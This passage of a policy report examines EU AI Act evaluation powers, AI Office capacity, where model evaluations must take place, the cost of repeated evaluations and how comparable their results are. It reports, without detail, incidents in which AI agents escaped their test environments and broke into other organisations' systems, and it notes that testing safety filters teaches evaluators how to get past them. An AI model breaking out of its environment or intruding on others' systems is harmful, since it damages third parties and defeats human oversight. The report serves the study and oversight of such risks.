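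The Commission did not at first name the companies it had contacted, as AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* notes. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites an October Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. According to that report, both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found these insufficient. That finding alone would not justify an evaluation to check compliance, because Article 92 refers to information gathered under Article 91, not to voluntary documents.

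The Commission then sent the two companies more questions, about the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. According to ECO, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent the questions on Friday 6 November. She wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had taken place in Europe. She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had learned of some from the press and still lacked an overall picture. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the Commission's questions about the breaches to October. Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

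In early December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. This statement rules out an access decision against either company by then. There is no public report of one against any other developer, but the implementing regulation does not require the Commission to announce such decisions. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September, but it had obtained access through negotiation, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

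Formal proceedings could also settle how far the Act applies to a company's internal testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, argue that the rules do not cover research, testing or development. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the Commission can enforce the rules "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. An unnamed official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said more cautiously that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market.

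On either official's account, the Commission could investigate a model's escape that had already done damage. It is much less clear whether the Commission could order access to an unreleased model that had stayed inside its test environment. A developer could refuse, arguing that the model is not yet on the market, and the EU courts might have to decide.

### Staff, expertise and secure computers

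The AI Office has far stronger legal powers than UK AISI or CAISI, but it needs staff who can test frontier models to use them. In June 2026 the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. An Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7 at the end of July described an expansion by 38 people, yet in October AFP put the office's total at around 125. The sources may count staff differently, so it's hard to tell how much the office has grown.

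The safety unit is small for its workload, even by the higher staffing figures. Its staff have to understand developers' safety documents and answers to information requests, as well as any tests the unit runs itself. UK AISI spent five months building a single cyber range with outside help. The AI Office could use existing tools such as Inspect, but someone would still have to design the tasks, run them safely and defend the results against a well-funded company's lawyers. Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that recommends having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Benifei also considers the AI Office badly understaffed, though he thinks the Act correctly anticipated the danger of agents escaping control.

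Outside experts can fill some of the gap. The scientific panel has 60 members, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. But Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators able to assess frontier models as even thinner than the office's own staff, and a strict reading of the independence rules could shrink it further.

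More experts would not settle every disagreement because, as Martino Lena points out, they would still grade models against standards that developers set. Commission officials evaluating a model could choose their own tests, but they would still have to explain why a result makes the risk unacceptable when the developer's risk tiers allow it.

A lack of secure computers may limit the Commission more than the law does in the short term. Anyone who stole the weights of a model that is good at hacking could run it without safeguards, so the Commission needs a very secure place to store them. It also needs enough computing power to run long tests. When journalists asked in May how the Commission would protect access to such models, Regnier gave no details, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. By September the Commission was working on its own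 secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until these are ready, testing through an API or on the developer's own computers is more realistic than demanding the weights, which the regulation also allows.

Political pressure could also make the Commission hesitate. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and most of the developers the Commission would want to test are American. Such pressure does not always work, since the Commission fined Google €890 million under another digital law in July 2026. Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases led to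 a fine in the first year.

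## Whether evaluations have to take place in the EU

EU law does not require anyone to test a general-purpose AI model on EU soil. An American company can evaluate its model in California, hire outside evaluators in London and report the results to the European Commission. The Commission still wants more of this work done in Europe, because it worries about depending on foreign companies and governments for access to the strongest models and for knowledge of what those models can do. It plans to have an evaluation body operating in Europe in 2027.

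### What the legal texts require

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate, requires state-of-the-art methods and adversarial testing but does not specify a place, so the model and the computers used to test it can be anywhere. Article 54 does have a territorial rule, which requires a non-EU developer to appoint a representative in the EU who keeps a copy of the technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the model's release.

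Another part of the Act does restrict where assessors can be based. Article 31 requires notified bodies, which check certain high-risk AI systems such as biometric software before they go on sale, to be established under the law of a member state, though Article 39 allows exceptions for bodies from countries that have an agreement with the EU. The Act has no such rule for evaluators of general-purpose models, so it would be hard to argue that Article 55 implies one.

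The Code of Practice does not add a requirement that evaluations take place in the EU. In the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), an evaluator's independence depends on its ties to the developer. The suggested qualifications are a doctorate, a published test method or three years of relevant work, and none of them requires the evaluator to be based in Europe. The closest provision to a rule about location is Appendix 4.2, under which signatories must keep a secure register of all "devices and locations" where they store the weights of unreleased models, but those locations can be outside the EU.

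There is also no general rule on where the Commission's own evaluations must take place. Article 92, in the Commission's current version of the Act, allows access through an API, which lets a tester in one country use a model running in another. Under Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, a developer's outside lawyers and experts may have to read confidential documents "at the Commission's premises", but the regulation has no equivalent rule for testing a model.

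The Commission could still require a test to take place in the EU through an individual access decision. Each decision sets the technical means and conditions of access, so the Commission could order a developer to deliver its model's weights to a secure computer in, say, Luxembourg. It would have to show that this was appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, which would be difficult if remote access were enough.

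According to the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), at least four-fifths of the panel's 60 experts, or 48 people, should be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. The quota is based on nationality rather than location, so a French researcher who lives in Montreal counts towards the 48. It applies to the panel as a whole, and the implementing regulation sets no quota for experts whom the Commission finds through a separate call or hires under a contract.

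Official summaries can make the duty sound more territorial than it is. The European Commission's press release *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that advanced models must be evaluated "before the models are placed on the EU market". This specifies when developers must evaluate and which market triggers the duty, but not where the evaluation must take place.

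Lawmakers would probably have to amend the Act to make every developer test in the EU, because a new clause in the Code would bind only the companies that accepted it. A location rule could also conflict with trade commitments. The EU's trade agreement with Britain, for example, generally prevents either side from requiring the other's service companies to set up locally, or from restricting data flows by requiring the use of local computers. British evaluators could argue that a location rule breaches the agreement, though its exceptions, including one for security, might allow it.

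### Why the Commission wants evaluators in Europe

The European Commission's Action Plan of 7 July 2026 describes an urgent need for the EU to have "some of this evaluation expertise" and the infrastructure that goes with it. The Commission wants Europe to have a share of the work, and nothing in the plan would stop developers from using evaluators elsewhere.

The plan gives two kinds of reason, one about safety and the other about dependence on foreign AI. Officials want to know early what a new model can do, and they think a credible group of European evaluators would increase trust in the EU's rules. Most frontier models also come from outside the EU, and decisions about who may use them often follow "non-transparent, foreign-led processes". The Commission warns that without its own models, computing power and data infrastructure, Europe would rely on systems that others could suddenly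 switch off.

These reasons call for different remedies. A European power company that wants to use a strong model to find flaws in its software needs access to it. The AI Office needs to know how dangerous the model is and whether its safeguards work. A European evaluation centre would help the AI Office directly, but it would help the power company only if the evaluation led the developer to offer wider access.

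The same plan therefore addresses access separately. The Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, are to write a "Blueprint" by the end of 2026 with criteria for deciding which European organisations should get access to models with strong cyber capabilities. They also want developers to announce planned access programmes early. The Blueprint will be guidance and impose no new obligations, so developers can ignore its criteria.

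### The evaluation body planned for 2027

The Commission intends to launch a call for an "EU evaluation capacity for AI models", which it expects to be operational in 2027. Developers could hire this body as an outside evaluator under the Code, and it would test what a model can do and how well the developer's protections work. The results would help developers meet their obligations and give the AI Office evidence for its supervision. The Commission also wants the body to provide early warnings about systemic risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology.

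The European Commission says in a footnote that the new body "will not be a conformity assessment body". In EU product law, conformity assessment bodies check whether products meet legal requirements, and companies need their certificates to sell some products. The planned body would only supply evidence, and its results would not by themselves determine whether a developer could release a model. Developers could also keep using METR, Apollo Research or any other evaluator that meets the Code's standards.

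The planned body is separate from another project in the same plan, a secure testing platform that ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are to develop by the end of 2026. The platform is for organisations that want to test whether a model is useful for cyber defence. They will bring their own access keys, use their own tools and pay their own costs. A hospital might use the platform to see how well a model repairs flaws in a simulated copy of its network, but it would learn little about whether the model's developer had complied with the AI Act. The Commission says that the two kinds of testing need different skills and resources.

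Cybersecurity is the only subject the evaluation body must cover. Starting there makes sense, because Europe has many cybersecurity specialists. But if the body covered nothing else at first, it would be only a partial alternative to foreign evaluators, because signatories of the Code would still need other evaluators for biological and chemical risks, loss of control and manipulation, unless an exception applied.

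The body's relationship with the AI Office could also be awkward because, under the plan, it would serve developers and support the regulator at the same time. A developer might hesitate to hire an evaluator that could send the AI Office an early warning before the developer had finished its own assessment. If the developer did hire the body, the Commission would have to take that contract into account before appointing it for an evaluation under Article 92. The Commission could reduce the problem by settling in advance who pays the body, who owns the findings and when the AI Office receives them.

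The timetable is ambitious but possible. UK AISI built its first technical team in about a year. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a July 2025 statement by the experts who led the drafting of that part of the Code. They said UK AISI had an in-house headhunting team, made recruiting trips to California, paid technical staff unusually well for a government body and had a much faster hiring process. They warned that if the EU recruited in its usual way, many of the best candidates would go to places like UK AISI instead.

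### Who may take part

The Action Plan gives no budget or opening date for the call and no rules on who can apply, so it is unclear whether METR, UK AISI or a British company could join the new body. The plan's phrase "a European choice" for outside evaluations suggests that an EU organisation will at least lead the body. A foreign organisation might still contribute as a partner or subcontractor, or through a European subsidiary.

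An evaluator's eligibility could depend heavily on which EU fund pays. Britain joined Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, in 2024, so British organisations can normally apply for its grants. Britain did not join Digital Europe, which pays for putting digital technology into use. For security reasons, the Commission can also exclude EU-based organisations from some Digital Europe calls if they are controlled from outside the EU. An American evaluator might therefore be ineligible for those calls even if it has an office in the EU.

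The European Commission selected participants for its July workshop on evaluators by their experience of testing models and the quality of their published work, and did not require them to be based in the EU. The scoring system discussed there covers qualifications and independence, according to the Commission's description in October. These examples don't determine who can receive public money for a permanent centre, but they suggest that the Commission's AI Office does not regard being based outside the EU as a defect in an evaluator.

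The AI Office has also turned to European companies for help with its own work. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* describes a consortium of two consultancies, Capgemini and Wavestone, and France's national testing laboratory, LNE. They will model cyber risks, develop evaluation tools and carry out technical assessments when the AI Office asks for them. ITPro does not identify this consortium, which works for the regulator, as the body planned for 2027. That body would also work for developers.

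ITPro suggests that the programme could lead to mandatory technical audits before developers deploy their strongest models in the EU. That would go beyond the present rules, under which the Commission can evaluate a model but does not have to approve it before release. Even mandatory audits would not have to take place in Europe unless lawmakers required it.

### The access disputes of 2026

The Commission wrote its plan after European officials had struggled for several months to get access to American models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, UK AISI had already tested it under its voluntary arrangement with the company, but EU officials had trouble getting any access.

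The Commission could not yet order Anthropic to cooperate, because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August. Although the AI Act had been in force since 2024, the EU had to rely on persuasion in this dispute, as Britain does. Britain was better at persuasion because it had a specialised institute that developers already knew and that could offer them useful findings in return.

In June, the US government created a different kind of obstacle by restricting foreign access to Anthropic's models. A company's willingness to cooperate may not help if its own government forbids it. If the restriction affected UK AISI at all, it did not do so for long. In the last week of July, the institute was running Mythos 5 in the cyber tests in which agents acted against real people and organisations.

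The Action Plan followed in July, and its section on access reads like a response to these events. The European Commission wants the Blueprint to include contingency measures in case a developer "or a third-country authority" restricts or withdraws access to a model. The Commission will also explore whether the EU and its member states could buy access jointly. A joint contract would give the EU more bargaining power with a developer but little protection against a US government order.

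By September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5. It had negotiated with Anthropic for access, which came months after the model's release, according to Bloomberg. ENISA's task is to protect Europe from cyberattacks, so its tests do not replace an AI Act evaluation by the AI Office. But they show that an EU body could get a restricted American model without a compulsory order or a rule that testing must happen in Europe.

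The AI Office is now in a stronger position because it can fine a developer that refuses access. But neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation has an exception for developers whose own government forbids them to cooperate. A company subject to both an American ban and a European access decision would have to break one of them or stop selling the model in the EU. Because a fine requires intent or negligence, the company could argue before the EU courts that it had shown neither. It might avoid the fine that way, but the Commission would still not have access to the model.

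### What member states have proposed

Some governments want more than the Action Plan offers. Hungary has proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team. According to Martino Lena, the team would put EU safety staff inside the laboratories that build the models. Finland and Estonia have called for independent capacity.

The Hungarian idea would bring European evaluators closer to the models, but it would not move the tests to Europe. Most of the laboratories are in the United States, so the team would do much of its work there. The arrangement would resemble embedded evaluation, on which the European Commission plans a workshop in January 2027. But METR works inside Anthropic by invitation, while an EU team would include public officials from a jurisdiction that can fine the company. Neither the company nor the US government would necessarily welcome them.

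Independent capacity would be useful if a developer or a foreign government withdrew its cooperation, because European evaluators would still have their staff, test questions and simulated networks. They might lose access to the model, however, since even a European centre that makes its own judgements can depend on an American company for access.

### Moving the model or moving the evaluators

"Testing in Europe" can mean that the evaluators are in Europe, that the model runs there, or both. The table compares three ways of giving European evaluators access to an American model.

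| Arrangement | Where the model runs | Advantage for the EU | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access from Europe | On the developer's computers | Quick to set up, and the weights stay where they are | The developer or its government can cut the connection |
| European evaluators in the developer's offices | On the developer's computers | Evaluators can see internal tools, earlier versions and how staff work | The company and the host country must let them in |
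| A copy of the weights in a secure European centre | On European computers | Testing can continue if remote access ends | Another place from which someone could steal the model |

Remote access is enough for many tests. UK AISI's cyber evaluations, for example, mainly require a model that can work for a long time on a simulated network. The network can be in Europe while the model runs elsewhere. Evaluators who want to study the model's internal signals need deeper access, but a developer can provide that on its own computers.

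Having the weights gives the EU the most independence but also creates the greatest danger, because they could be stolen. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which someone could copy in about 13 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second. The developer could not monitor or switch off the stolen copy, which might also be a version without safeguards.

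Under the European Commission's Code, signatories must prevent unauthorised copying of unreleased weights to devices they do not manage, encrypt the weights during transport, and inspect the sites that host them. These rules are awkward to apply to a computer in a government test centre, because the developer would have to account for a copy on a machine that somebody else controls. The Code also recommends, where appropriate, confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a chip is processing it. This could let the centre run a model without its staff being able to copy the weights, but it could also hinder evaluators who need to inspect or change the model's internal state.

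The centre would also have to defend itself against stronger attackers than ordinary criminals. The Code defines a non-state threat as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A foreign intelligence service can spend far more, and a building that held models from several companies would be an attractive target. The added risk is smaller for a model already on sale, because cloud companies run some American models in European data centres. But those copies have safeguards around them, and unreleased models may not have left the developer's own computers.

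American export controls could prevent the transfer. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply, but a later administration could revive it. US export law can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so sending European evaluators to California would not necessarily avoid the controls.

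### Resilience and its price

The events of 2026 are a good reason to have European evaluators. A regulator that can't test a model or understand somebody else's test has to take the developer's word for what the model can do. European staff with their own tools could check a developer's claims, notice a badly designed evaluation and start work quickly when the Commission obtained access. If Washington restricted access again, they could at least examine the results and records that had already reached Europe.

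A legal duty to test in Europe is much harder to defend. Developers would have to repeat work that qualified evaluators had already done elsewhere, or move it to a place with fewer of them. Either would raise their costs. The duty would also create demand for European evaluators faster than anyone could train them. The Code's drafters assumed that its safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but each may release several models a year, and every serious evaluation needs people who know both the model and the risk. If there were too few such people, tests would probably be shorter and weaker.

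A rule that evaluations must take place in the EU would not protect the EU against the danger that worries it most. If the US government forbade a company to give foreigners access to a model, the rule could keep the model off the EU market but could not give European laboratories access to it. Attackers elsewhere might still use the model against European hospitals and power grids.

The new evaluation body could begin with open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, which it can download and run on European computers without anyone's permission. These models have no secret weights to protect. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 only months behind closed models on cyber tasks. European staff could gain experience by testing such models and learn what criminals can already do, while the Commission negotiates over the closed ones.

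## What repeated evaluations cost developers

CAISI, UK AISI and an external evaluator under the Code of Practice may all test the same model before release, in addition to the developer's own tests, and the Commission may test it again afterwards. No developer seems to have published what this costs. Figures exist for the cost of running public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), the budgets of government institutes and the length of some tests, but apparently not for staff time, legal work or the share of the total spent on tests that somebody else has already done.

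### Computing

Computing is the easiest cost to estimate because AI companies charge by the token. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a project that ran nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or roughly $500 per model and benchmark. A single run gives a noisy result, and running everything eight times to reduce the noise would raise the bill to about $320,000, or $36,000 per model. Harder tests cost more. Testing one agent on PaperBench, where it has to reproduce the work in 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500, including grading.

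The cost of a run also depends heavily on the model. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark on natural hazards and the Earth's systems, cost $3,272 to run on Claude Fable 5 and $44 on DeepSeek V4 Flash. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass of a coding benchmark cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive model it compared. At that rate, a team that ran 24 passes while adjusting its tools would spend about $53,000.

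These figures are for public benchmarks, and the dollar amounts are mostly based on what customers pay for tokens. A developer running its own model probably pays less. Twelve attempts at UK AISI's hardest cyber range used only about $2,000 worth of tokens. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, so even $36,000 of testing is less than 0.1 per cent of that.

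Computing costs are a bigger problem for evaluators than for developers. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities costs millions of dollars a year. That is very little for a large developer, but it could use up a good part of CAISI's $10 million budget.

### Staff, security and legal work

The developer's staff have to set up the evaluators' accounts, explain the model, fix faults and watch for misuse. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a developer may have few people who know how to give outsiders secure access, and that those people may not have time to do it. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation, and following common standards so that developers and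 evaluators have less to negotiate.

Developers can reuse some of this work. An interface built for UK AISI could also serve METR if both need the same kind of access. It would be less useful for an American test in a classified setting, or for a Commission evaluation in which the developer had to switch off its logs.

Each new party with access is also a security risk. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely but describe several ways they could do damage. An evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens may work out details of its architecture. An evaluator who tests the safety filters learns how to get past them, and that knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, records of what evaluators do, and interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's computers.

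These measures reduce the risk from each evaluator, but the total risk still grows with each one added. If each of three evaluators had a hypothetical 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 3%. Asking an existing evaluator to run an extra test would normally add less risk than bringing in a new evaluator.

Legal work is harder to share because each regime has its own agreements and reports. American states can add further duties. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules. That audit may take up the same staff's time, even though it doesn't repeat a test of the model's capabilities.

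Christoph (2026) warns in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that a compliance team could end up preparing "five different packages" if every jurisdiction designs its own template. He proposes a common format for reporting evaluations that would still let evaluators use different methods.

Taxpayers bear much of the cost of government testing. UK AISI alone has more than 100 technical staff, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. Dividing CAISI's budget from August 2024 to May 2026 by its 40 or so evaluations gives about $440,000 for each, which suggests that staff cost much more than tokens. The figure is rough because the budget also pays for CAISI's other work and some of its evaluators come from other agencies.

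### Delay to release

Delaying a launch could cost a developer more than all the other expenses of repeated evaluations combined. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $20 million a week. A three-week delay would postpone $60 million in revenue, more than a thousand times the $36,000 of computing in the earlier example. The developer might recover some of that money later, but it might also lose customers to a competitor that launched first.

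There is little evidence that outside tests have caused delays on this scale, partly because the tests have been brief. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, well short of the 20 business days the Code suggests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also found that outside evaluators rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch. Developers would need some of that time for their own tests and launch preparations even without outside evaluation.

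Longer tests would be more likely to delay a release. They would also give the developer more time to change the model during testing. If the changes were large, the evaluators would have tested a different model from the one released and might have to repeat part of the work.

The delay also grows if governments insist on taking turns to test a model. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* attributes this to Politico's unnamed sources, and neither company had confirmed it. The models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) came out on 22 September.

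If the report is right, the companies did not wait for UK AISI to test the models before releasing them. A developer with a fixed launch date can avoid a delay by skipping a voluntary test. The last evaluator in line then loses the chance to run its test, and other people lose the benefit of its findings. But testing in the US first does not always have this result. UK AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

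### What developers complain about

Developers have published surprisingly little about duplication between governments. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry association, explicitly excluded assessments of regulatory compliance from its report on third-party assessments. It does acknowledge that comprehensive replication takes time and computing resources that "impose real costs", and says evaluators therefore more often repeat only selected tests, such as those with surprising, safety-critical or borderline results. It also accepts that some further testing is useful, because confidence in a model's safety grows when independent parties reach similar conclusions by different methods.

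Industry groups objected more strongly to the Commission's draft implementing regulation in April 2026, but mostly over intrusive access and procedure. BSA (2026), a software association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted the Commission to drop third-party access to weights, arguing that controlled access through an API, joint testing or secure computing environments would be enough. It also warned that countries with weaker security or hostile intentions might copy the EU's demand. That warning bears on repeated evaluations, because a developer that has handed its weights to one government will find it harder to refuse the next.

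CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) objected, among other things, that one expert could test models from several competing developers. The expert might leak one company's secrets to another, or give them all the same advice, leaving them with the same weaknesses. Both concerns are reasonable, but a rule against sharing experts would make testing more expensive. Each developer would need different people from an already small pool, and those people would have less experience of other companies' models.

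The final regulation met some of the objections. The Commission lengthened the minimum time for answering its preliminary findings from 14 days to 21, although CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks. It also let developers comment on the choice of an expert and put limits on switching off logs, but it kept the most intrusive forms of access.

BSA and CCIA Europe represent companies with an interest in lighter supervision, and neither estimated the costs. But AI Office officials and independent experts also wrote in a joint article that evaluations should provide meaningful information about risk without excessive burdens on developers, according to MLex's *AI evaluations should avoid excessive burdens, EU officials say in joint article*.

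### An illustrative example

No measured totals are available, so this example uses invented figures to show where the savings would come from. Suppose three bodies each want to test a model for cyber, biological and chemical risks. For each body, the developer spends three staff-weeks on set-up and four on each risk area, which makes 15 staff-weeks per body and 45 altogether.

Now suppose the other two bodies accept the first one's results on biological and chemical risks and test only cyber risk themselves. The first evaluation still takes 15 staff-weeks, but the other two take seven each. The total falls by 16 staff-weeks to 29, a saving of about 36%. The developer still has to do the set-up three times, which limits the saving.

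To work out the delay, assume that the developer assigns three people to each evaluation and that their work determines how long it takes.

| Arrangement | Developer's staff-weeks | Duration if tests run in parallel | Duration if tests run in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three full evaluations | 45 | 5 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Two bodies accept the first body's results in two areas | 29 | 5 weeks | About 10 weeks |

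Running the tests in parallel cuts the delay from 15 weeks to five, even if none of the bodies accepts another's results, but the developer needs nine people at the start instead of three. If the tests already run in parallel, accepting results saves staff time but doesn't bring the launch forward, because the other two bodies must wait for the first one to finish. A developer concerned mainly with its launch date should therefore care more about simultaneous access than about recognition.

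Accepting results also takes some work. If the developer spent one staff-week explaining the first body's results for each area that another body accepted, this would add four staff-weeks, raising the total to 33 and reducing the saving to about 27%.

The amounts are also modest for a large company. A developer that released four models a year would spend 180 staff-weeks on the three full evaluations, roughly the work of four full-time employees. Mutual recognition of results would save the work of about one and a half of them. That saving could matter more if these employees are among the few specialists who understand the model well enough to secure it.

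### What a second test is worth

A second evaluator may find something the first one missed, a benefit the example leaves out. Suppose each of two evaluators has a 20% chance of missing a particular hazard. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Out of 100 such hazards, the first evaluator would miss about 20, and the second would find about 16 of those.

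If the second evaluator misses exactly the same hazards as the first, the chance that both miss a given hazard remains 20%, and the second test adds nothing. Most real cases probably lie in between. For example, if the second evaluator has a 50% chance of missing a hazard that the first missed, the chance that both miss it is 10%. The chance could fall below 4% if the second evaluator looked where the first had not.

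If two of the bodies accept the first one's results instead of running their own tests, that saves 16 staff-weeks, but the chance that everyone misses the hazard rises from 0.8%, with three independent tests, to 20%. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the added risk would outweigh the saving. But if all three bodies would have used the same questions, tools and computing budget, they would probably have made many of the same mistakes, so skipping two of the tests would reduce safety only slightly.

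Evaluators share blind spots. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the institute's "The Last Ones" cyber range with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Two institutes that each stopped at 10 million would both have recorded a failure, and their agreement would have made the wrong conclusion, that no model could complete the range, look more reliable. Models solved about 8% of the institute's shorter cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

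Efforts to make tests cheaper can add to this problem. *EarlyEval* proposes predicting a run's outcome and stopping the run early. This makes sense for routine comparisons of coding tools, but it could hide a dangerous ability that appears only after many failed attempts. A second evaluator that used the same method to save money might miss it too.

A faulty benchmark can lead everyone who uses it to overestimate or underestimate a system. Hugging Face cites a customer-service test in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks as originally designed. Ten evaluators could all run that test correctly and still overestimate the weakest agents. An evaluator who wrote a new test would be more likely to notice the problem.

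Repeating a test exactly also has some uses. More attempts at "The Last Ones", for example, would have given a better estimate of how often Mythos Preview succeeds. But the first evaluator could have run them itself, without the cost and security risk of giving another organisation access. A different organisation is more useful for finding mistakes in how the first one set up, ran or scored its test, and for checking a result that the developer has an interest in.

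Additional tests also produce more false alarms. If each of two evaluators wrongly reports a hazard 5% of the time and their errors are independent, a harmless model has almost a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. A false alarm forces the developer to investigate and perhaps delay the launch. Charnock and colleagues expect better access to reduce both missed hazards and false alarms, so one evaluation with enough time and information may be more useful than two hurried ones.

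A second test is therefore most likely to be worthwhile when the possible harm is severe and the second evaluator uses different tasks, expertise or elicitation methods. For example, UK AISI's cyber tests and the NSA's classified ones would probably complement each other, since the NSA can draw on secret knowledge. Repeating the same automated questions on the same model with the same settings is usually wasteful, unless the first result is borderline or somebody suspects a mistake. If three governments each ran the same public biology questions, the second and third runs would add little.

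### Smaller developers

Fixed costs weigh more heavily on a small company. The 45 staff-weeks in the example are about a year's work for one person. A company with 5,000 employees could absorb that easily, but a start-up with 30 would spend about 3% of its annual staff time on each model. Legal advice is also a heavier burden for a small company, because its lawyers must read the same rules.

The EU's fines have a similar effect, because the maximum fine is always at least €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 million, that is 30% of turnover. The Commission could impose a lower fine, but a small company has more reason to pay for cautious legal advice. Language may also matter, because the implementing regulation would require a Chinese developer replying to preliminary findings to translate any documents in Chinese into an official EU language, while an American developer could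 submit its documents in English.

Most small developers don't face these costs, because the EU's duty to evaluate mainly covers models above the Act's computing threshold. At present, the companies whose models are retested most are generally those that can best afford it. CAISI's five announced agreements are with some of the richest companies in the industry. Mistral AI, a much smaller French developer, has signed the Code but has no announced agreement with CAISI, so it may need an external evaluator for the EU without also having to support an American test.

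Evaluation costs may not stay limited to the largest developers. Cottier found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, so smaller companies will be able to build models with capabilities that only the largest developers' models have now. The EU may not require evaluations of models that only match last year's best, but if a small company built an unusually capable model, the Commission could give that company the same duties as OpenAI.

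Such a company would also have to compete for evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum says that few people combine testing skills with deep knowledge of a risk, and a large developer can offer them long contracts and early access to the most interesting models. If a small signatory of the Code searched properly and found no evaluator, it could go ahead without an external evaluation. This would save it money but leave it without a second opinion.

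## Whether results from different evaluators can be compared

An institute can safely skip a test that another institute has already run only if it knows what that test measured. A score depends on the test's set-up as well as the model, and two careful evaluators can choose different set-ups. Government institutes have tested models together since 2024 to find out how much these choices affect the results. They now broadly agree on how to run and report simple automated tests, but agree much less on how to test agents and safeguards.

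### What changes a score

Two institutes that both report on "Mythos Preview" may have tested different checkpoints, as UK AISI did in its own tests in April and May 2026. One may also have tested a version with its safeguards off, in which case refusals would lower only the other's score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, warns in *Best Practice* (2026) that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. One provider might, for example, let the model read less text at a time.

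An agent's tools affect the score too, and the token budget can matter even more. UK AISI estimates the length of cyber task that a model has an 80% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would take. For one recent model, this was about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about four hours with 50 million. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low budget also understates the progress between them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the source of these findings, adds that a score may stop rising because of a limit on time or turns, even though the model could have done more.

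The number of attempts also changes the score. When CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, it gave the model ten attempts at each of 40 hacking tasks. According to US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the model succeeded in 35% of all attempts but solved 45% of the tasks at least once. The 35% figure measures how reliable the model is, while the 45% figure is closer to what an attacker with time to retry could achieve.

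Scoring rules also vary. The grader may be a person or another language model. A task may count as solved only if the agent met every criterion, or the agent may get credit for each one it met. Evaluators have to decide what to do with runs that never finished.

### The same tasks in Singapore and South Korea

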